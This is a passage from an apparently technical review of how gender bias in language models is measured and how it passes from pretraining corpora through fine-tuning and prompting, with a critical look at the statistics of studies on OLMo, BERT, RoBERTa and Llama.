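For CrowS-Pairs, Zhang and colleagues report mutual information of 1.04 bits between gender words and personality words and 0.92 bits between gender words and behaviour words. The first figure is again above 1 bit, which is possible because the calculation treats "him", "his" and "her" as separate words instead of grouping them into two genders. As a result, differences in grammar can look like differences in gender. Suppose that "he", "him", "she" and "her" are equally common, that "confident" occurs only near "he" and "she",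 and that "friendly" occurs only near "him" and "her". The mutual information between pronouns and traits is then 1 bit, but between gender and traits it is zero. The same problem may affect the real data, since "confident" has a pointwise mutual information of 2.09 with "her" and 2.01 with "him". Grouping the words by gender before the calculation would fix this.

### From a pretraining corpus to generated text

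To study propagation, researchers need a model whose pretraining corpus is public. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B and its corpus Dolma, which contains about three trillion words and word pieces. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and looked for gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had the model complete prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." fifty times each, under four sampling settings. They also tested OLMo 7B SFT, which was further trained on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct, which was additionally trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

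Their measure is the total variation distance from an even split. With two genders, this is simply the difference between the share of women and 0.5, without its sign. They averaged it over the occupations:

| Source of the text | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Dolma (pretraining corpus) | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 |

A distance of 0.25 corresponds to a 75/25 split, and 0.35 to an 85/15 split. These splits diverge from an even one by 0.19 and 0.39 bits. The change from corpus to base model therefore looks like a 40% increase when measured by distance and a doubling when measured by divergence.

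Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in the Dolma corpus. Each occupation's share of women in the base model's output correlated strongly with its share in the corpus, but the output contained even fewer women. Prompt type and sampling settings explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women, so sampling settings probably did not cause the amplification.

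Different counting rules may have caused part of the difference between corpus and output. Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders, but their formula for the corpus counts all gendered words. Suppose that 100 texts about surgeons each contain one word for each gender they mention, and that 60 mention only men, 20 only women and 20 both. Counting words gives 80 male and 40 female words, a distance of 0.17 from an even split. Discarding the mixed texts leaves 60 male and 20 female words, a distance of 0.25. The same texts would therefore appear more biased under the rule for outputs than under the rule for the corpus.

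The average distance also doesn't show whether women are overrepresented or underrepresented. Dolma and OLMo 7B Instruct both score 0.25, but Dolma underrepresents women in most occupations while the Instruct model overrepresents them. The distance also doesn't show whether gender depends on occupation. If 75% of both the nurses and the surgeons in a set of texts were women, the average distance would be 0.25, and knowing the occupation would reveal nothing about gender. If 75% of the nurses and 25% of the surgeons were women, the distance would still be 0.25, but the mutual information between occupation and gender would be 0.19 bits.

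For this reason, the patterns across occupations are more informative than the averages. Further training increased the share of women in most occupations, but by less in those traditionally associated with men. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the training data explain the overall shift. The example answers were more balanced than Dolma, with 61% male and 39% female associations, and the preferred answers were less imbalanced than the rejected ones. They did not test this by varying the data, and they also gave the further-trained models questions instead of unfinished sentences, which could account for some of the shift.

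### Adding stereotypes to the training text

A match between corpus and output does not prove that one caused the other. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) tested the causal link by changing the corpus. They trained 162 small transformers and 81 n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. Each model learned from about 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences plus none, a third or all of 1,000 stereotypical sentences written by GPT-4o. The full set made up only 0.07% of the data.

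The bias score is the share of CrowS-Pairs, over all nine categories of bias, in which a model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability. The average for a selection of the small transformers rose from 0.433 without added stereotypes to 0.483 with a third of them and 0.524 with all of them. The n-gram models' scores hardly changed. The numbers of layers and attention heads had no significant effect on the transformers' scores. So a very small change in the corpus can affect a transformer's word probabilities, although the average for larger models of 12 to 14 million parameters fell slightly, from 0.513 to 0.491.

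These scores are hard to interpret as amounts of bias. If 0.5 is neutral, adding a third of the stereotypes made the small transformers less biased. Some of the n-gram results probably do not reflect bias. With simple smoothing, which gives unseen sequences some probability, the 6-gram models scored about 0.26. Ties are a more likely cause than anti-stereotypical bias or instability, which is how Kabir and colleagues interpret the result. Most five-word sequences in the test never occur in the training text, and simple smoothing then gives every possible next word the same probability. Two sentences of the same length can therefore receive identical scores, and the formula counts a tie as a non-stereotypical choice. With Kneser–Ney smoothing, which also uses shorter sequences and so produces fewer ties, the 6-gram models scored 0.49.

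The four approaches use different scales:

| Study | Quantity | Unit | Neutral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mutual information between group words and trait words | Bits | 0 |
| Steinborn and colleagues | Difference between two Jensen–Shannon distances | None | 0 |
| Thaler and colleagues | Total variation distance from an even split | None | 0 |
| Kabir and colleagues | Share of pairs in which the stereotype is more probable | None | 0.5 |

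Only Zhang and colleagues' corpus measure is in bits, and it describes test datasets, not a model's pretraining corpus, so subtracting it from a measure of the model's output would not show how many bits the model added. Thaler and colleagues come closest to such a comparison because they use the same scale from corpus to output, but that scale does not measure dependence.

### Overall balance and segregation by job

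Most commercial models have secret training data, so outsiders can only study their output. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models Using Information-Theoretic and Statistical Analysis* (2025) describes such a test on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all since replaced by newer models. The researchers asked each model twenty times per job title to create a "perfect persona" and assign it a gender. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's gender distribution from a uniform one, in which a third of the personas are male, a third female and a third of another gender. This equals log₂ 3 minus the entropy of the model's distribution, so it ranges from 0 to 1.585 bits.

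The choice of baseline has a large effect. A model that assigned male and female equally often, and no other gender, would have a divergence of 0.585 bits. GPT-4o produced 1,514 female and 1,262 male personas, which gives 0.591 bits excluding the few others. Nearly all of its apparent bias would then come from the lack of other genders rather than the imbalance between women and men.

By total deviation from the uniform distribution, GPT-4o had the smallest skew of the four models and Gemini the largest, because Gemini's personas were mostly women. Yet GPT-4o separated the genders most sharply by job, with women in healthcare and men in engineering. These findings are compatible, because the average divergence over equally weighted jobs has two parts:

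average divergence per job = divergence of all personas together + I(gender; job)

The first part measures the model's overall preference for some genders, and the mutual information measures how much it segregates genders by job. A model that made every nurse female and every engineer male, in equal numbers, would have an overall divergence of 0.585 bits, the same as a model that chose between female and male by coin flip for each persona. But the first model's mutual information would be 1 bit, while the second's would be 0. The mutual information is more relevant for measuring stereotypes.

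The study's details call for some caution. It describes Llama 3.1 8B as having about 190 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. It also makes contradictory claims about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reporting that it produced no non-binary personas and that it produced significantly more of them than GPT-4o.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the genders with each other, which avoids the question of an ideal distribution. The researchers had three open models write almost 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, with prompts that specified the child's gender, nationality, religion and social class. Another model extracted the adjectives describing the main character, and the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the adjectives for boys and for girls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median divergence was higher in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical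 gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Qwen 3 8B, the two groups of languages had similar values.

Grammatical gender can inflate this measure. In Spanish, a curious boy is "curioso" and a curious girl is "curiosa". If the count treats these as different words, two stories that differ only in the child's gender will have a positive divergence. Researchers need to reduce adjectives to a common form before they interpret such a difference as a stereotype.

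A low divergence can also mislead. In stories by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models, a related measure of differences between boys and girls stayed close to zero on every dimension. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited vocabulary and generic plots, not to fairness. If a model describes every child as "brave" and "kind", the measure has little difference to detect.

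### Training a model to reduce mutual information

If bias is a statistical dependence, developers can train a model to reduce it. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, do this for the dependence of a model's output Y on a stereotype B, given the context C. Their target is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; B | C) = average of D( p(Y | C, B) ‖ p(Y | C) )

It is zero if adding a stereotype to the context never changes the distribution of outputs. Computing it exactly would require the probabilities of all possible responses, so they approximate it one word or word piece at a time:

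1. Another language model extracts 3,953 stereotypes from two existing datasets, such as the claim that women lack technical competence. It also writes a fair counterpart for each, in this case that technical competence depends on individual skills.
2. The model being trained receives a neutral task, once by itself and once with a relevant stereotype added to the prompt.
3. At every position in a fixed reference answer, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution with the stereotype from the distribution without it.
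4. Training reduces the average of these divergences. Two further terms in the training objective preserve the reference answer and move the distribution with the stereotype toward the one with its fair counterpart.

The exact formula compares each distribution with the average over all stereotypes, while the approximation compares it with the prediction for the neutral prompt. At any given position, the approximation never underestimates the mutual information between the stereotype and the next word, so training lowers an upper bound on it. However, this mutual information measures how strongly a model reacts to a stereotype stated in the prompt, not how much its ordinary answers depend on gender. If the neutral prediction already contains a stereotype, both distributions can match and still be biased. Lan and colleagues added the fair counterpart for this reason.

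The method changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and was tested on three models. On Phi-4-mini, the full method improved eight bias and accuracy metrics by an average of 22.9%, compared with only 2.4% without the mutual-information term. But the term did not help on every test. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.06 to 55.63 with the term and to a slightly better 55.00 without it.

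Their results for Qwen3-4B show how much test format matters. BBQ asks questions about short scenes, and in its ambiguous scenes the correct answer is that the text does not give enough information. A bias score of zero means the model's answers lean neither toward the stereotype nor against it.

| Test | Neutral value | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous scenes | 0 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
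| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 57.50 | 56.25 |
| StereoSet | 50 | 67.54 | 67.02 |

Before any debiasing, Qwen3 appears almost perfectly neutral on BBQ but prefers the stereotype in about two thirds of the StereoSet items. One reason is that it correctly answered "unknown" to 91.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, which left few answers in which a bias could appear. StereoSet compares two words and has no "unknown" option. The debiasing training barely changed Qwen3's preference for stereotypes on StereoSet. The published percentages fit a test of 191 items, and if the test was that size, the entire improvement was one item.

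### Matching outputs and hidden associations

The main objection to comparing distributions is that matching outputs do not prove that a model's representations contain no gender information. A difference in outputs does prove that they contain some, because any dependence between a prompt's gender and the response has to pass through them. Steinborn and colleagues similarly warn that a model with a neutral score on their measure may still encode biases that appear in use.

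Adding an instruction to a prompt can easily change a model's outputs without changing its weights. In an experiment with GPT-4o, 60% of the personas it generated for fifty job titles were women and 40% were men. After the researchers added an instruction that encouraged gender diversity, 46% were women, 44% were men and 10% were non-binary. The divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 0.61 to 0.22 bits. Removing the instruction restores the original distribution.

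Defenders of output measures reply that people are harmed by what a system does, not by what its vectors contain. Thaler and colleagues argue that measures on outputs show more clearly how bias affects users. For example, an employer that uses a chatbot to draft job advertisements needs to know whether the advertisements differ by gender, which a compression score cannot show.

The reply is strongest when the test prompts resemble those of actual users, because an output distribution describes a model only for the prompts that produced it. For example, the debiased models of Lan and colleagues switch on the adapter only if an input has a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to a known stereotype. Otherwise they run the original model, so a gendered prompt just below the threshold gets the same answer as before the debiasing.

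## How much pretrained bias survives fine-tuning and prompting

Gender bias in a classifier can come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both, so detecting it does not show who can fix it. If it comes mainly from pretraining, responsibility falls largely on the few organisations that train large models. If it comes mainly from the fine-tuning data, removing bias from the pretrained model achieves little, and every developer of an application such as a recruiting tool has to examine their own data.

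Steed, Panda and colleagues introduced the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. It holds that the social biases a model absorbs in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. A weaker version holds that the pretrained model mostly, but not entirely, determines the harm. Their experiments suggested that the harm came mainly from the fine-tuning data.

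### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, predicting occupations from Bias in Bios biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments in a set of almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the second task, they tracked 50 terms for genders, races, religions and sexualities.

For occupations, they measured bias in the pretrained model (upstream bias) with sentences such as "She is a surgeon" and "He is a surgeon". They compared the probability p of each sentence with its probability when the occupation is hidden, which corrects for "he" being the more common word:

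upstream bias = log(p_she / prior_she) − log(p_he / prior_he)

Downstream bias was the logarithm of the ratio between the true-positive rates for biographies of women and of men. Zero is neutral on both scales.

They then altered the model before fine-tuning in three ways:

- They replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, so that the model had no pretraining at all.
- They added random noise to its word embeddings.
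- They applied SentDebias, a method that estimates which directions in the embedding space carry gender and subtracts them, at up to 50 times its normal strength.

Downstream bias on the biographies hardly changed. At every strength of SentDebias, the classifier still correctly identified male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female surgeons. The model without pretraining had almost the same pattern of gaps across the 28 occupations as the pretrained one (a correlation of 0.93), though it was less accurate (80.4% compared with 86.3%). This is the best evidence that the bias comes from the task's data. A model that starts with random weights has no stereotypes from pretraining, so the biographies alone must have been enough to produce the gaps.

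### What the regression explains

Upstream and downstream bias did correlate in the unmodified model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for the identity terms in comments. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, because the same cultural patterns appear in both the pretraining text and the task data. To test this, they fitted a regression that predicts downstream bias from upstream bias and from "dataset bias", which is the share of women in each occupation or the share of toxic comments among those that mention an identity term. These are the main results:

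| Task and models | Coefficient, upstream bias | Coefficient, dataset bias | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, unmodified RoBERTa | 0.043 | not included | 0.031 |
| Occupations, unmodified RoBERTa | −0.068 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Occupations, all pretrained versions | −0.018 | 0.633 | 0.085 |
| Toxicity, unmodified RoBERTa | 0.569 | not included | 0.073 |
| Toxicity, unmodified RoBERTa | 0.568 | 0.657 | 0.292 |
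| Toxicity, all pretrained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 | 0.241 |

In the unmodified occupation model, upstream bias alone explains 3% of the variation in downstream bias, while upstream bias and the share of women in each occupation together explain 50%. Across all pretrained versions, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women is associated with a 6.5% higher ratio of true-positive rates. Lowering upstream bias by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, is associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

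The regression probably understates how much the pretrained model matters for occupations. It treats each of five template sentences as a separate observation, and noise in the single-template scores pulls the upstream coefficient and R² towards zero. The correlation of 0.43 across occupations corresponds to 18% of the variation, not 3%. The two predictors also explain much less in the larger regression, where R² is 0.085 after adjusting for differences between models.

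For toxicity, upstream bias contributes to downstream bias separately from dataset bias. The upstream coefficient stays at 0.57 when the regression includes dataset bias, but it should shrink if dataset bias were the common cause that explained the link. A typical change in dataset bias still has a larger effect than a typical change in upstream bias. For gender and occupations, the upstream coefficient is no longer positive once the regression includes dataset bias, which is consistent with a common cause.

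### Two sources of the same stereotype

The gaps persisted when Steed and colleagues subsampled the biographies to balance women and men, although balancing should have closed them if the imbalance were the cause. The gaps with and without balancing correlated at 0.94. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method, it more than halved their gap correlation until they retrained the classification layer. The results may differ because Orgad and colleagues left in the pronouns, which balancing makes useless for predicting occupation. Without pronouns, the remaining clues to gender are words like "mother", whose use differs between occupations in subtler ways.

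The toxicity task shows more clearly why changing one source can fail. Steed and colleagues deleted mentions of the identity terms from the fine-tuning comments, with and without pretraining. The figures are the correlations between each model's pattern of bias and that of the ordinary pretrained model:

| | Comments unchanged | All mentions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

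The association between "gay" and toxicity disappears only when both of its sources, the pretraining text and the labelled comments, are removed. RoBERTa evidently learned from its pretraining text that "gay" often appears in abuse, and it labelled the word as toxic even when it stood alone. A model without pretraining learned the same association from a small number of comments. Since either source is enough to produce the association, an experiment that removes only one will make that source look unimportant.

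Steed and colleagues qualify their own conclusion in the same way. They advise developers to focus on the quality of the task data, but add that pretraining makes a model more resistant to simple corrections of those data. The table mostly concerns groups other than women and men, and they did not run the same four-way comparison on the biographies.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, came closer to doing so. They repeated the design with BERT and confirmed the main results, including that balancing failed. They then searched BERT's embedding space for words close to "he" and "she", checked the list by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After fine-tuning on this text, the pretrained model had less downstream bias for every occupation, and the model without pretraining had almost none.

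This supports the claim that developers can reduce bias through their own data, but does not fully support the claim that the data are its only source. The pretrained model retained more bias than the untrained one after the same deletions. The remaining bias may come from pretraining, or pretraining may just make BERT better at using weak clues left in the text. The search also relied on what BERT had learned about gender in pretraining, since an untrained model has no meaningful neighbours for "she".

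### A case against the task data

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, reached the opposite conclusion with film reviews. They fine-tuned seven public models from the BERT family to predict whether an IMDB review is positive. To measure bias, they made two copies of each test review, one with every gendered term in its male form (such as "actor") and one with every gendered term in its female form ("actress"), and compared the predicted sentiment. A fair classifier should predict the same sentiment for both copies.

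They trained each model under nine conditions, combining three lists of gendered terms with three versions of the training reviews: unchanged, with the listed terms removed, or doubled so that every review appeared in a male and a female version. Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a highly significant bias, 41 in favor of male versions and 16 in favor of female ones. In their reading, deleting or balancing the terms had no considerable effect, but the choice of pretrained model did. Compared with BERT and RoBERTa, biases were about half as large in DistilBERT and about twice as large in ALBERT. Larger versions of a model also had larger biases. They concluded that the bias more likely came from the pretrained models than from the reviews.

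Their own figures point to a larger role for the training data. In the smaller RoBERTa, the average preference for male versions was between 0.0016 and 0.0020 after training on unchanged reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on balanced reviews, it was at most 0.0002 in either direction. All the classifiers they name as having no significant bias were trained on balanced data. Balancing removed this model's systematic preference for men, but individual reviews still received slightly different scores, and the average size of those differences, regardless of direction, barely changed.

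The comparison between models is also weak evidence of inheritance. Jentzsch and Turan report that all seven models learned from similar text, so the differences between them may reflect architecture and size more than stereotypes in the corpus. The study had no control model without pretraining. The effects are also tiny. The largest average difference was 0.017, and with 25,000 test reviews, a much smaller one can be statistically significant.

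The two sides also chose tasks that favour their conclusions. Occupation labels correlate strongly with gender, so a model fine-tuned on biographies learns the stereotype again. Whether a film review is positive has little to do with whether it mentions men or women, so associations from pretraining are easier to detect.

### Prompting leaves the weights alone

The bias transfer hypothesis should be most likely to hold for prompting, because no further training overwrites what the model has learned. Sivakumar and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Their study developed from a 2024 workshop paper by Mackraz and colleagues, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models*.

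They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because those studies used one measure for the pretrained model and another for the task. They use selection bias for both, which is the gap between how often a model picks an occupation with a male pronoun and how often it picks it with a female one. They compute this gap for all forty occupations in WinoBias. Before prompting, the model continues a text, and its word probabilities determine which of two occupations it prefers. After prompting, it answers a multiple-choice question, with or without solved examples.

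The two sets of forty values correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models, and at 0.97 or more when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On BBQ-lite, a question-answering test, the lowest correlation for each category ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. Giving Llama 3 8B up to 100 solved examples changed the size of the bias more than its pattern. Using 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes and gave more weight to the most biased occupations reduced the average bias from 27.8% to 15.1%, but the correlation was still 0.91.

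Prompts that aimed to remove the bias had mixed success. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Addition to the prompt | Average selection bias | Correlation with bias before prompting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Request to revise the answer | 29.6% | 0.97 | 93.6% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 5.7% | 0.69 | 90.3% |
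| Claim that "all" workers in each job are of the less typical gender | 18.1% | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| Claim that "most" are | 9.3% | −0.47 | 96.0% |

The successful methods did not work equally well in other models. With placeholders, the correlation was still 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but Llama 3 70B had by far the highest reasoning score of the four and responded less than the smaller Llama 3 model. Pretrained bias can also persist when the correlation is negative. With the "all" claim, the correlation for Llama 3 70B was −0.80, so its original stereotypes still predicted its answers well, but in reverse.

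The two measurements share the same weights, occupations and kind of sentence, which makes the high correlations less surprising. Pooling male-typed and female-typed jobs can also raise the correlation. Suppose that male-typed jobs average +30 points and female-typed ones −30 in both formats, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group and no relationship between formats inside the groups. The overall correlation would still be 0.90. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. Their results show that an ordinary prompt does not reverse which jobs a model associates with men and which with women.

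### Removing the stereotype before the decision

A more direct test is to reduce the model's bias first and then measure its decisions. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this for decisions about money and work in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, and extended the experiments in a revision titled *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini.

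Their training data consist of questions such as "Who are wealthy?" with a stereotypical answer ("men") and an anti-stereotypical one ("women"). The training objective has four parts:

1. One term lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer.
2. Another raises the probability of the anti-stereotypical answer.
3. A third penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities, so that the model ends up balanced rather than biased the other way.
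4. The last is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new model on unrelated questions, which discourages other changes in behaviour.

Without the balancing term, Gemma gave the anti-stereotypical answer a probability of 1. When the term was included, the gap between the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi.

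The researchers then used the original and treated models on three datasets about income, employment and credit. They turned each table row into text, such as "hours-per-week is 50. sex is Male." In one setting, they froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on its representations. In the other, they fine-tuned it with a small adapter. In the fine-tuned setting, 23 of 27 comparisons of fairness measures improved. The improvements were mostly small, as these figures for income prediction show:

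| Model | Fall in the stereotype gap | Difference in positive predictions, before → after | Equalised odds, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89% | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma | 85% | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi | 93% | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

"Positive predictions" are predictions of an income above $50,000, and equalised odds compares error rates between women and men, much as separation does. Part of the remaining difference in positive predictions is unavoidable for an accurate classifier, because more of the men in the data have high incomes. This income difference does not make unequal error rates unavoidable, yet equalised odds improved by only 7% to 11% when nearly all of the measured stereotype was removed.

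The statistical tests count only how many of nine combinations of model and dataset improved, so they do not address this difference in size. Eight improved for both measures in the table, which gives a p-value of 0.019. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a direct or steadily increasing relationship between intrinsic bias and fairness in decisions. Their results still count against the strongest reading of Steed and colleagues, because an intervention before fine-tuning changed decisions, mostly in the right direction. Combining that intervention with counterfactual augmentation of the task data gave more consistent gains than either method alone, as one would expect if both sources contribute.

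### How far adaptation rewrites the model

The disagreement depends partly on how much of the pretrained model is left after adaptation. Prompting changes none of the model's weights, while fine-tuning on biographies can change all of them. Steed and colleagues found that this fine-tuning replaced even the intrinsic bias. When they repeated the pronoun test on the fine-tuned model, the share of women in the task data predicted the result, but the model's bias before fine-tuning did not. Orgad and colleagues measured a fall in gender compression after fine-tuning, which also indicates substantial change.

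Instruction tuning also changes the weights, but has much less effect on occupational stereotypes. In the comparison by Sivakumar and colleagues, it reduced average selection bias from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The values before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The effect therefore depends on more than the amount of training. Training on biographies with occupation labels gives a model new associations between jobs and gender, whereas most instructions involve neither.

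In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked occupational gender bias in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a public version from each stage of training. They asked every version for stories about workers in fifteen occupations without stating a gender, then had another model identify the worker's gender in each story. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share of female characters from 50% to 76%, but from 5% to only 14%.

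Male-dominated jobs such as carpenter and mechanic remained the least likely to have female characters. Thaler and colleagues had also found more women but persistent stereotypes in an earlier OLMo model. The fine-tuning text does not readily explain the shift, because although it contains 7.7% more female than male words, its mentions of most of the fifteen occupations are predominantly male. Different prompts may account for part of the first increase, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction.

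Swapping the fine-tuning data between two pretrained models would separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more cleanly, but none of these studies does this. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did it for 32 cognitive biases, such as responding differently to a "90% survival rate" than to a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds each. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter groups, was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random.

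Even 0.104 indicates loose groups, and most of these biases have nothing to do with gender. The researchers also trained adapters instead of all the weights, which could exaggerate the influence of pretraining, although fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that different biases may have different sources. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on example answers raised its overall proportion of biased results from 17.8% to 35.8%. Biases that persisted when the question was reframed more often matched the pretrained model's preferred answer, while less persistent biases more often came from fine-tuning.

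### Measuring both ends alike, and in bits

The disagreement is also about measurement. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that a model's associations and its fairness across groups can be completely independent, and reports no correlation between the two in widely used models. If this is right, a low correlation between a pronoun test and a gap in true-positive rates is not evidence that pretrained bias has disappeared. Sivakumar and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same measure twice, but as a result their downstream task closely resembles the upstream test.

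Almost all of these results are gaps, ratios and correlations, and none of the studies measures in bits how much gender information passes from one stage to the next. This makes some results hard to compare. For example, a true-positive-rate ratio of 1.3 could mean that a classifier recognises 65% of male and 50% of female surgeons, or 13% and 10%. With equal numbers of women and men, a surgeon's gender provides 0.017 bits of information about whether the classifier recognises them in the first case and 0.0016 bits in the second, about a tenth as much.

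Measuring bias in bits would also have separated its size from its pattern. If Llama 3 70B picked an occupation half the time, with exactly the model's average selection bias (22.0% before prompting and 9.9% after), the mutual information between the pronoun and the choice would fall from 0.035 to 0.007 bits, or by 80%. Yet the pattern across occupations barely changed. For OLMo 3, the mutual information between occupation and gender at each training stage would have shown whether later training reduced occupational segregation or only made women more common in every occupation. The odds ratios cannot show this because their regression estimates a single shift for all fifteen occupations.

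Steed and colleagues left open whether SentDebias removed gender information that fine-tuning on the biographies then restored, or never removed much that a classifier could use. Both would leave the same gaps in the predictions, but the description length of gender in the representations would have shown which happened.

Mutual information, like correlation, is symmetric, so neither can identify the source of a bias by itself. Identifying the source requires an intervention on both possible sources, like the four-way comparison of pretraining and deleted mentions in the toxicity task. None of these studies has run that comparison on occupations and measured I(R;Z|Y), the information that gender adds about the prediction once the true occupation is known, in each of the four cells.

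## When extractability and bias benchmarks disagree

Developers usually judge a debiased model by its benchmark scores. A better score means that the model's word probabilities have changed, but gender may still be just as easy to read from its representations. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured both in the same models, using description length for the representations and three benchmarks for the word probabilities. They conclude that debiasing often improves the scores without removing gender information, and sometimes makes that information easier to extract, though some of their figures support this much better than others.

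### Gender information layer by layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar studied encoders, which turn text into vectors but do not generate text. Their main models were BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and JINA Embeddings, a newer encoder common in systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. At every layer, they used the online code to measure how far the representations of 396,347 biographies compress the gender labels. They define a layer as biased if its compression exceeds that of the same layer in an untrained copy by more than a threshold δ, so they repeated the measurement on copies with random weights. They do not specify a value for δ.

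Across the models, compression falls through the early and middle layers until, near the end of the network, gender is easier to extract from the untrained copy than from the trained model. Compression then rises steeply and peaks in the last layer. BERT-large has high compression from the first layer, but BERT-base does not. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret the pattern as two phases, in which a model first abstracts away from gender and later reintroduces it.

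"Reintroduces" cannot be literally true, because by the data-processing inequality, a layer cannot contain information about the text that the previous layer lacked. The gender information must survive the dip in a form that is harder for the probe to extract. It may also move between words, because a transformer has a separate vector for every word at each layer. The paper does not specify which vector represents the biography. If it is the special token at the start, as in the study by Orgad and colleagues, the late rise may occur because the model gathers information from the other words into that vector.

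### Four debiasing methods and three benchmarks

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four ways to debias a model:

- Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on text with changed gender words.
- ADELE uses the same kind of text but trains only small added modules.
- Dropout randomly switches off more of the network's units than usual during training, in the hope that the model will rely less on accidental correlations.
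- Orthogonal projection removes gender-related components from the representations.

Developers can use augmentation and dropout during or after pretraining, but the other two methods only after it. The results below are those for which the paper gives a final-layer compression. The StereoSet score here combines neutrality with language ability, and the DiFair score covers sentences with no clue to gender. The ideal score is 100 on both and 50 on CrowS-Pairs. Bits per label are 1 divided by the compression, based on the usual definition of compression rather than the inverted formula printed in the paper.

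| Model and method | Compression | Bits per label | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untreated | 23.47 | 0.043 | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 |
| BERT-base, dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 |
| BERT-large, untreated | 23.08 | 0.043 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| BERT-large, augmentation in pretraining | 11.98 | 0.083 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
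| BERT-large, augmentation afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

Dropout in BERT-base is their example of a method that improves the benchmarks while making gender more extractable. Both changes are small. The published CrowS-Pairs percentages fit a test of 262 sentence pairs, so the fall from 58.02 to 57.25 comes from two pairs. The rise in compression from 23.47 to 24.63 shortens the probe's code by 0.002 bits per label. Without a margin of error for either figure, this is weak evidence of a conflict.

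The two versions of BERT-large with augmentation are a better example. Their DiFair scores are almost identical and their StereoSet scores are close, but compression is 11.98 in one and 20.34 in the other. Someone who looked only at these two benchmarks would consider the models equally debiased. But the difference in codelength is only about 0.03 bits per label, and gender remains very easy to extract from both. With just one model of each kind, other differences between the training runs may also have contributed.

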